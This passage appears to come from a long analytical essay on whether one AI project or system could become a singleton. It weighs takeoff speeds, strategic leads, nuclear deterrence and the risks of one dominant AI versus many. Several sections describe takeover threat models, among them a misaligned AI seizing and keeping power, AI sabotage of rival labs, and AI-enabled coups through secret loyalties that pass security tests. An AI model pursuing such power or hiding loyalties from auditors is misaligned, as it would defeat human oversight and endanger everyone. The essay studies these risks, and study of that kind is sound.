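The last row relies on the steepest part of the curve, which Ord's floor on generation time might rule out. If it does, growth would become exponential again and the ratio would stop rising once the rival reached the same pace, though it could settle at a very high level. At ten times the starting pace, software quality would double about every two weeks, so a rival four months behind would trail by almost nine doublings, or a factor of nearly 500. It would catch up only when the leader reached the limits of its hardware or data.

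Software quality is also an imperfect guide to what a system can do, because a modest improvement might turn failure at a particular task into success. Suppose a new model could break into a well-defended network that its predecessor had never managed to enter. A developer one generation behind would lack that ability altogether, even if its software were only slightly worse.

### Do the gains stay with the leader?

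The calculation assumes that the rival's delay stays the same, but rivals can copy, buy or steal what the leader discovers. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single project could race ahead of everyone else, though both thought machines would eventually outdo people at most mental work. Their blog posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a very rapid takeoff.

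Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge able to take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive than others, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

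Hanson applied the same reasoning to Bostrom's book in a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources can overtake the world only by innovating faster than everyone else put together, and Hanson saw no reason to expect that. Others would benefit from any improvements the project sold, and if it kept them to itself, it would give up the revenue that would pay for growth. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 imagining that a blacksmith could forge "industry" by himself and then use it to command a city.

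Yudkowsky answered that AI systems with different designs would find it hard to use each other's improvements. A system can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to a system that works differently. Systems sophisticated enough to trade such improvements could probably do AI research themselves, so a takeoff might already have begun by then. He also thought Engelbart was a poor comparison, because better tools had not changed the brains of Engelbart's team, whereas an AI could improve the system that was making the improvements.

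Neither position has held up completely. Hanson expected software to take centuries to rival human abilities, and he thought a better learner would need separate improvements in hundreds of kinds of learning. Companies now train one general model to write, program and do mathematics. But developers borrow from each other far more easily than Yudkowsky expected. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, notes in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the Chinese model Yi-34B had essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed.

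Christiano has since taken up Hanson's side of the argument. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds a superintelligent one. That earlier AI will already have transformed the economy and the world's armies, and the first superintelligence would then face opponents who are nearly as well equipped. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

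In KatjaGrace's discussion, Christiano also calculated that a small team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. When another participant objected that the team might need to outmatch only the world's armies, Christiano replied that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than those armies. On the same arithmetic, a company that spent 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano made an exception for sudden changes in what is valuable. If AI research quickly became the world's most important resource, a company with 0.01 per cent of all resources might end up with 90 per cent.

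Current leads are short. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes a slight widening since October 2025. The lag is longer in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model on its index of cyber capabilities was six to seven months behind. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

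These lags measure time, not the gap in capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open model GLM-5.2 scores 51 on a different index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at that point scored 60. If progress sped up, the lag could stay at a few months while the gap in capability grew, as in the calculation above.

The short lags support Hanson and Christiano, but they come from a period when companies quickly sell access to their best models. A company that kept its best model for its own research might be further ahead than any public index could show.

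### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that this kind of hoarding could let one project win even if progress is as gradual as Christiano expects. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), he accepts for the sake of argument that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still sees at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI will be able to take over the world.

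He starts from military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships soon outclassed those steamships. He estimates that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the world of 1910. No state ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries, so the great powers kept each other in check. But if history ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead, and if it ran 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would.

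Kokotajlo uses a simple model to show how a project could build such a lead. Each project publishes each discovery it makes or keeps it secret, and can use its own secrets as well as everything public. The project with the most secrets then has the most knowledge, even though the rest of the world is discovering far more. It doesn't have to out-innovate everyone else, which Hanson assumed was necessary.

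This answers Hanson's objection in principle, but the resulting lead may be small. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 discoveries a year, while the leader keeps 12 a year to itself and the runner-up keeps 10. After five years the leader can use 5,060 discoveries and the runner-up 5,050. The difference would be decisive only if the secret discoveries were much more important than the public ones, or if they sped up the leader's research so much that the gap widened by itself. Kokotajlo expects the second, which again requires high returns to research effort.

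His argument also depends on the secrets lasting. He thinks spies and leakers would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, because they would still be people working in ordinary institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. He grants that England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, because smugglers got blueprints and skilled people past customs officers. But he thinks secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from an AI project.

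The comparison with the Manhattan Project may be too reassuring, because the Soviet Union had to produce its own nuclear material, whereas a thief who steals a trained model has the finished product. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their most important algorithms or the models themselves. Bostrom expected even a rival who watched the leader closely to take months to switch to the leader's approach. A participant in KatjaGrace's discussion asked why the rival couldn't just run the leader's code. Another answered that the code might depend on particular hardware, and that the rival might need time to realise its own approach was losing.

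Kokotajlo's most detailed scenario contains an arithmetic mistake. In it, the leading companies stop publishing, and spying and leaks reduce the leader's advantage from a year to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, they would be worth 5 to 50 years. Six months would reach his own threshold of 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast, which is toward the top of his range. His argument still shows that a gradual takeoff need not keep rivals level.

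His historical examples also nearly all come from before 1945. Since then, a technologically backward state with nuclear weapons has been able to deter a far more advanced one.

### What could a large lead achieve?

A more capable AI does not automatically give its owner power over others, because someone has to use it against people who will resist. The student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) argues that competitors need only enough technology to block a takeover, which they can usually acquire sooner than the means to carry one out.

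In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a practical test for such an advantage. An actor passes if it could stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continued to advance, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so, which rules out a weapon its owner would never use. This power is narrower than world government, but an actor that had it could probably acquire the other powers of a singleton in time.

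Cyber power is the quickest route because software needs no factories. Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking that could shut down a less advanced state's armed forces. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the effect would last. He argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that states can isolate their most important systems from outside networks, and that damage to communications is usually temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with force. But he accepts that a one-sided advantage in cyber conflict could greatly strengthen a conventional attack in the short run.

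A leader might do better to use cyber power against rival AI projects. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a leader that automates AI research, interferes with its adversaries' AI development and then builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested that an AI could take over poorly defended computers and then keep other AIs out of them. Such sabotage could stretch a lead from months to years, which the slower routes to dominance would require.

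Economic growth is one of those slower routes. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that robots and automated research could raise growth to tens of per cent a year. If two economies started at the same size and grew by 30 and 3 per cent a year, the first would be about ten times as large after a decade. Before nuclear weapons, that advantage would have been enough to win almost any war. But Fearon points out that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States. The United States has not been able to make it give them up.

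Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive lead in military technology is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of only months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

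The example shows how badly an army can lose to better technology. But the coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them. Fearon argues that a brilliant design for a drone swarm would still need factories, supply chains and thousands of decisions by organisations whose members want different things. AI and robots could speed up this work, though probably not to the few weeks in which software might improve. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and its government still stayed in power for another 12 years after the defeat.

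Persuasion could in principle make fighting unnecessary. Fearon concedes that not much could be done about an AI able to convince huge majorities of anything, but he calls the idea fanciful. He expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division. But an AI might not need to convince a majority. In KatjaGrace's discussion, one participant cited the few hundred Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. Others objected that the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have allies too. From outside, its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice. The AI would have to be useful to one side for this to happen, and division among humans would help it.

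### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years, the United States had atomic weapons and its only serious rival had none. That lead was far longer than the gaps between today's AI developers, yet the United States did not come to dominate the world, perhaps because it was unable or unwilling to.

The United States may have been unable to turn its early nuclear lead into control of the world, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived enormous losses in the war against Germany. It also seems to have been unwilling. Pimpale writes that senior officers and others called for a preventive war in the late 1940s and early 1950s, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Eisenhower objected to the number of deaths, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t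 end nuclear deterrence* also attributes American restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints.

If the bomb was too weak, a more powerful technology might succeed where it failed. If it failed because of restraint, a more ruthless leader might have succeeded with the same weapons. A participant in KatjaGrace's discussion suggested that the United States would have refused a gamble with equal chances of world hegemony and destruction, while an AI indifferent to risk might accept it. Bostrom likewise thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage.

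While the United States alone had nuclear weapons, it could have used them to stop the Soviet programme only by starting a war and killing vast numbers of people. A leader in AI might be able to sabotage a rival's computers without killing anyone, which would be much easier to justify. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore good evidence that a long lead in one weapon may not bring domination, but weaker evidence that a leader in AI would hold back.

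### Could superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Scholars at LawAI, an institute for law and AI, think that whether AGI would break deterrence matters more than who develops it first. Aschenbrenner believes it would, because he expects better sensors, swarms of small drones and cheap missile defences to let the leader in AI disarm a nuclear power without taking significant casualties.

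Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably be unable to neutralise an enemy's weapons. The leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of them or an almost perfect defence against those that survived. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that all had to work at the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. A more intelligent planner would still lack the information to calculate its chances. The defender could hide, move or multiply its weapons, add decoys and find other ways to deliver them, each of which is much easier than finding and stopping every weapon.

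As long as some retaliation is likely, greater strength does not settle a conflict. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. Winter-Levy, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calls this a "balance of nerves". He and Lalwani add that even a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough weapons to do terrible damage to the United States.

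*Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey, 2023) reviews four books that dispute the theory behind this argument, namely that mutual deterrence makes nuclear states compete less and go to war less often. But Avey finds that parts of the books' own arguments support the view that fear of unintended escalation restrains war. Fearon's case depends mainly on this narrower point, and he agrees that nuclear states can still fight and that one with better AI might seize territory its opponent did not consider vital.

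Pimpale makes a more specific case against Fearon in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. Suppose a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million. The defender then spends ten dollars for every dollar its enemy spends. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the leader's interceptors might cost 100,000 dollars while the enemy's missiles still cost a million. The enemy would then spend ten times as much on each new missile as the leader spends to stop it. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

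His figures do not quite support the conclusion. A tenfold saving would reduce the cost of the interceptor from 10 million dollars to 1 million, which only evens the contest. Reaching 100,000 dollars would require a hundredfold reduction, but much of the cost of aerospace manufacturing comes from materials and physical work. The leader would also need years to build enough interceptors, satellites and other equipment. Its rivals could see much of this happening and would have time to expand their arsenals, improve their own AI or, more dangerously, attack before the leader finished. But Pimpale identifies a weakness in Fearon's argument. The defender's many options protect it only if it can afford them, and a large enough gap in AI could make each one cost more than the leader's response.

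A very fast takeoff is the hardest case for those who trust in deterrence. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that it "could really change the calculus", because the defender might have no time to respond. Fearon argues that if we can imagine any ability the laws of physics allow, nothing can be defended against and we can't usefully discuss policy. That is reasonable advice for a government, but it doesn't show that such abilities are impossible.

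Fearon's argument is stronger when the leader is months or a few years ahead. Such a leader might overwhelm states without nuclear weapons and become immensely rich, but it would not be a singleton while several nuclear powers could still refuse to obey it.

His argument is about states, however, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. Deterrence works by threatening things an opponent values, usually its cities and people. An AI pursuing its own goals might not care about either, although it would still need power stations and data centres. Nuclear weapons also give no protection against a takeover from within. A faction or an AI that gained control of a nuclear-armed government would acquire its arsenal, which would then deter other states from intervening.

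## Would one dominant system be worse than many?

Anyone who wants to prevent a singleton needs a reason to think the alternative is better. Bostrom thought a singleton could be good or bad, and that a bad one could ruin a whole civilisation. Whether the benefits of a good one are worth that risk depends on who or what would rule and how much harm competing powers would do.

### What a good singleton could do

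Bostrom begins with arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war and could cause extinction if future weapons are destructive enough. Each side arms because the other does, and neither can safely stop first. A singleton would avoid this problem because it would have no equal to arm against.

A race to colonise space could be wasteful for similar reasons. Robin Hanson's 1998 model predicts that, without a singleton, competing colonists would burn up the resources they were competing for. Colonists who use more resources to travel faster arrive first, so all of them are under pressure to do the same.

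Bostrom also thought a singleton could prevent extreme inequality. If one state, elite or individual gained a decisive technological lead, it could harm everyone else or take enormous resources for itself. That winner might itself become a singleton, so this is an argument for creating a fair singleton first.

His last example is evolution. Among many competing minds, those that put everything into growth could gradually crowd out those that spend time and resources on anything else, even if nobody wanted the resulting world. A singleton could change which traits succeed, for instance by limiting how fast any group may multiply.

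Treaties might solve some of these problems without a singleton. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, points out that arms races and wasteful colonisation races leave every participant worse off, so all of them have a reason to agree to stop. He is more worried about "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume. A locust might burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted to use those resources for something else couldn't do the same without destroying them, and the locust has no reason to sign a treaty because it likes the race.

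Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require somebody to stop such agents from arising or becoming powerful. This is the strongest part of the case for a singleton, since no bargain could stop them. But he finds the necessary control frightening. It might include limits on which minds people may create, on reproduction and on technology, and he isn't sure it would work. He also doubts that a world of locusts would be entirely worthless, because they would need great intelligence to build spaceships and might well be conscious.

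### All the eggs in one basket

Any government can turn bad, but if a singleton does, everyone suffers at once. Bostrom's main objection is that there would also be no other societies to limit the damage. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system today, others overtake it, and they may invade or intervene. Some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions eventually reach those who stay, and reformers can copy more successful societies. East Germany, for example, lost millions of people to the West, and when its government fell, West Germany offered a working alternative.

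A good singleton could reduce this danger by preserving different societies within it, but a bad one would have no reason to do so and might last forever. Bostrom adds that creating a singleton by force could cause great harm if its opponents were strong, although trying to prevent one could also cause harm.

Duettmann, in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, adds several dangers of concentrating power in one organisation. Its top position would attract ruthless people, and its technology would attract thieves and extortionists. Its staff would also test their AI for deception less thoroughly than independent developers and users around the world could. She argues that unipolar government has historically gone along with totalitarianism and even genocide. This evidence is only indirect, because it comes from centralised states that had foreign rivals, which a singleton would not have. Those states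 did terrible things despite their rivals, so a ruler without any might be worse still. But some of them also used foreign enemies to justify repression, and a singleton would lack that justification.

### If the ruler is a misaligned AI

Most people who fear an AI singleton expect a misaligned one to kill everyone or leave them powerless. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an AI with no concern for human welfare might have reasons to hold back. In his example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips needs zinc that people own. As long as people can punish theft, trading serves that goal better than stealing. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can flee to whichever AI takes the least, so each has to limit how much it takes.

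In Thompson's model, people are worse off under one AI than under several. Nobody can flee a single AI, but a patient one would leave people enough to keep producing, because it would want to take from them again next year. Even if the AI had no long-term interest in humanity, people could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive unless it paid in advance. The worst outcome is possible only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares only about the near future.

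This argument depends on whether the AI gains more by taking a share of what people produce than by replacing them. Suppose people mine 100 tonnes of zinc a year and would stop if the AI took all of it. By taking half each year, the AI would have more by the third year than if it had taken everything at once. But if its own machines could mine 200 tonnes a year from the same ground, it would do better to replace the miners. A patient AI would be more willing to pay for those machines, so its patience would then make things worse for people.

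Thompson's monopolist spares people because it needs their work, but a superintelligence with good robots might not need that work for long. Carlsmith expects human labour to become uncompetitive in almost every job as technology advances. Rivalry between AIs would then do little to protect people either, since no AI would gain by attracting people who had nothing to offer it.

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of being ruled by an aligned one. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth will be aligned, and people might join a coalition, as small states do in international politics. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many AIs would be safer than one, unless the AIs were likely to fight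 one another for long periods and kill people.

Their conclusion also depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect people. Suppose there are 20 AIs, and each is aligned or misaligned independently of the others. If one aligned AI is enough, then even if each has only a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one is. But if a single misaligned AI could destroy everyone, all 20 would have to be aligned. Even if each had a 90 per cent chance, the chance that all of them were aligned would be only about 12 per cent. A single ruling AI with the same 90 per cent chance would be far safer. In practice, developers use similar methods, so the AIs might well share the same faults. Having many would then matter less either way.

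### If an aligned AI serves everyone

Bostrom's case for a singleton is most convincing if the ruler is an aligned superintelligence that keeps the peace and otherwise leaves people alone. But people disagree about what such an AI should do for them, so somebody would have to decide how it weighs liberty against safety, or the interests of people alive now against those of future generations. Duettmann warns that central control could permanently lock in values that much of the world rejects.

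Moral views also change. If a superintelligence had taken over in 1700 and permanently enforced the views of the most powerful people of the time, slavery might never have ended. An aligned singleton would therefore have to let people change its goals. It could hold elections, or let regions live by different rules so that people in one region could see another's mistakes. This would restore some of the outside correction that Bostrom thought a singleton would lose. But it would work only as long as the AI kept accepting correction, since nobody could force it to.

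An aligned singleton could also turn out worse than people expect. Carlsmith observes that central control appeals to people when they imagine the perfect version, which they may not get. Even without tyranny, they might get the ordinary faults of guilds and monopolies, such as incompetence, stagnation and the suppression of anyone who tries something new.

### If a small group rules through AI

An obedient AI could also serve a few people at everyone else's expense. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains how this could happen even in an established democracy. Would-be dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, warn others or change sides. If an AI could do these people's jobs, a would-be dictator would no longer need their cooperation.

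A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to him alone. The leaders of an AI company might instead train a secret loyalty into their systems. Military robots with such a loyalty could pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. Or a few senior people in a company or government might keep the best AI to themselves and use its superhuman abilities in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain enough power for a coup.

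*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator might keep power by using a fully loyal force of drones and robots to suppress any uprising. Automated armies would also be tempting targets for hackers, because a successful attacker could take control of the weapons instead of just disabling them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and to have auditors check them for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. They want governments to set rules for their own use of advanced AI, supervise AI projects more closely and buy the AI for critical systems from several suppliers. An AI that refused an illegal order would do what a conscientious soldier does now, and using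 several suppliers would make it harder for anyone to control the whole army through loyalties hidden in one company's AI.

The people who would have to adopt these proposals are often the people the proposals are meant to restrain. A president or chief executive who planned to seize power would try to weaken the audits first. The checks are therefore most likely to work if institutions adopt them early, while AI still cannot replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires.

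A coup in one country would lead to a singleton only if that country could dominate the rest. This is a problem for those who want a democracy to win the race, because winning could give it that dominance. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay ahead partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States.

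Rule by a few people might still be better than rule by a misaligned AI, because most human rulers want at least some other people to live and prosper. But a coup could also lead to an AI takeover. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then keep the power it seized.

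### The case for many powers

A world with many AIs gives people more chances to correct their mistakes, whereas a misaligned singleton would not let them try again. If the first powerful system among many turns out to be faulty, other systems can help contain it while developers study it and build the next one differently.

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) disputes the common expectation that competition between AIs will destroy everything humans value. He calls a future with one supreme AI "AI monotheism" and a future with many "AI polytheism". In the usual pessimistic version of AI polytheism, AIs multiply until resources run short, and those that care about anything else lose to those that care only about reproduction.

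Millidge answers that life on Earth has competed in this way for billions of years without any one organism defeating all the others. Even plankton, which all live in much the same water and sunlight, have evolved into many species. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it, and its advantage shrinks. He compares this to a coalition forming against a would-be conqueror, who can be stronger than any single rival but still weaker than all of them together.

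Competition also produced human kindness and fairness, according to Millidge. Groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't, so people evolved friendship to sustain cooperation and anger to punish cheats. AIs might develop similar values under similar conditions, which include roughly equal power, opportunities for mutually beneficial trade, and enough repeated contact for reputations to matter. A singleton would have no equals in power, so Millidge thinks alignment matters much more if there is only one AI.

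He also lists reasons why AIs might not meet these conditions. Some may become far more powerful than others. Two AIs that each want only one thing, such as paperclips or staplers, would have less to trade than people with many different wants. AIs might also merge instead of cooperating, or calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them instead of following a rule against it.

A more serious problem for humans is that cooperation among equals may not extend to anyone weaker. People evolved to be kind to one another, but this has done little for the animals they farm. AIs could similarly build a peaceful and varied civilisation that had no place for humans. Millidge's argument is therefore more reassuring about whether a world shaped by competition would have value than about whether people would keep any power in it.

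Duettmann looks for ways to keep people in a stronger position. One is to build many specialised AI services instead of a single general agent. Another is to give each person an AI that finds partners, negotiates agreements and checks that others keep them. Such assistants could make it easier to solve some of the coordination problems that Bostrom thought might require a singleton. Duettmann claims only that people have explored a multipolar future too little, not that it is certain to be better or more likely.

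### How a world of many powers could go wrong

**Conflict.** *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which many people own AIs that follow orders and can improve themselves. Any owner could tell an AI to hide, build its own factories and develop weapons until it was ready to attack. If the first to attack would probably win, even peaceful owners would have a reason to strike first. The essay compares this to the nuclear standoff, which the world has survived so far with only nine nuclear states. It suggests that a handful of governments with superintelligence could coexist for a time, but that the danger grows with every new owner. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that a single AGI with an incentive to seize power could destabilise a system of AGIs.

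**Proliferation.** The more people have access to powerful AI, the more of them could use it to make biological weapons or launch devastating cyberattacks. A balance of power does not remove this danger, because a small group may be able to kill millions even if it is too weak to take power. Deterrence also fails against attackers who are willing to die or whom nobody can identify.

**Loss of human influence.** People could also lose power without any AI attacking them or planning a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies and governments currently need people. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the American economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If companies replace workers with AI, less of the money reaches ordinary people, and their choices as consumers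 matter less. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Competition could drive these changes, because companies and countries that keep humans in charge may lose to those that don't.

In the milder version, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but few in which people notice and fight back, as people facing major upheavals often have. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. Such conflict would make a smooth decline less likely, but the resisters might still lose, particularly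 if countries that resisted fell behind those that didn't.

A singleton could stop this competition by forbidding anyone to replace people in important roles. But if it relied on AI workers and soldiers, it would not need people either. Protecting their influence would then be optional, whereas governments today have to pay attention to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) disputes the argument that one well-aligned system would be safer than many because several systems can collude, become deadlocked or drive each other to lower standards. It argues that this compares an ideal single system with a badly understood group. A single system would also have to deal with people, institutions and other software once in use, so its designers cannot avoid these problems by building only one. This reply is convincing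 for a company's dominant AI product but weaker for a true singleton, which could overrule anyone who got in its way.

### Beliefs that decide the matter

The answer depends largely on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, a singleton would probably be misaligned and people would get only one try, whereas many systems would at least give them time to learn. If it is easy, the main danger comes from the people who give the AI its orders. In that case, those who fear dictators will want several powers, while those who fear terrorists and wars will be more inclined to accept one.

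People also disagree about whether attack or defence is easier. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein express this in a simple model, in which the first AI defeats the second if:

attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build its defences will be ready in time. But if the attack takes 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, the first AI wins. In cybersecurity, more investment may favour the defender. If a network has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender will almost certainly miss the one the attacker found. If both sides find all 100, the defender can fix them all. Many powers can live together and contain an occasional rogue if defence is easier, but a multipolar world may be violent and may not last if attack is easier.

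Finally, people have to judge which errors they could still reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely shared AI is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on whether people can hold the powerful to account and contest their decisions. A world of many powers could still form a singleton later, but a singleton might never allow other powers to emerge. Anyone who is unsure therefore has a good reason to keep several powers in existence for now, unless their rivalry is likely to cause a catastrophe first, because extinction is also permanent.

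## Why is preventing it a collective action problem?

Several powers could all want to prevent a singleton and still race to build the system that might create one. Each may prefer that nobody build a superintelligence, but if it expects a rival to build one anyway, it would rather build one first. This is a collective action problem because when each party does what it judges best for itself, all of them end up worse off.

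Game theorists distinguish two forms of the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to stop unless somebody can enforce it. In a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who expects his partner to leave will go after a rabbit.

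### How one number changes the game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that can each develop AGI carefully or rush by neglecting safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a larger benefit than the other, which still gains from using it later. A country that rushes is more likely to beat a careful rival, but if either rushes, both face the expected harm from accidents, misuse or war.

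Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that a careful country has a 20 per cent chance of beating one that rushes. These numbers are only illustrative. Two careful countries have equal chances of coming first, so each has an expected payoff of 6. Each cell below lists country A's payoff first.

| | Shared cost 1: B is careful | Shared cost 1: B rushes | Shared cost 4: B is careful | Shared cost 4: B rushes |
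|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 | 6, 6 | −0.4, 4.4 |
| A rushes | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 | 4.4, −0.4 | 2, 2 |

With a shared cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by rushing whether B is careful (7.4 instead of 6) or rushes (5 instead of 2.6). The same is true for B, so both rush and get 5, although both could have had 6. With a shared cost of 4, the game is a stag hunt. Rushing against a careful rival now brings only 4.4 instead of 6, so neither country has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. The game changes when the shared cost passes 2.4, because rushing against a careful rival raises the chance of coming first by 30 percentage points, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second.

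Trust is then the only obstacle, and the countries need less of it as the cost rises. At a cost of 4, A should be careful if it thinks B is at least 60 per cent likely to be careful too. At a cost of 24, 10 per cent is enough. But if A is sure that B will rush, it should rush too, however high the cost, because in the model the full cost applies as soon as one country rushes. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second rushing country might add to the danger, which would give A a reason not to rush.

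Better safety technology can leave countries worse off in this game. If researchers found more reliable ways to control AI, the shared loss might fall from 4 to 1. Two countries already in a race would gain, each getting 5 instead of 2. But two countries that had trusted each other to be careful would now be in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would drop from 6 to 5.

A smaller prize makes cooperation easier. If the winner gave 2.5 of its benefit to the loser, coming first would be worth 7.5 and coming second 4.5. Even with a shared cost of 1, rushing against a careful rival would then be worth 5.9, slightly less than the 6 from being careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that sharing enough of the prize would remove the incentive to race, which it concludes is otherwise the only rational strategy even when it could ruin everyone. But a winner with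 a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise to share, and nobody could enforce the promise.

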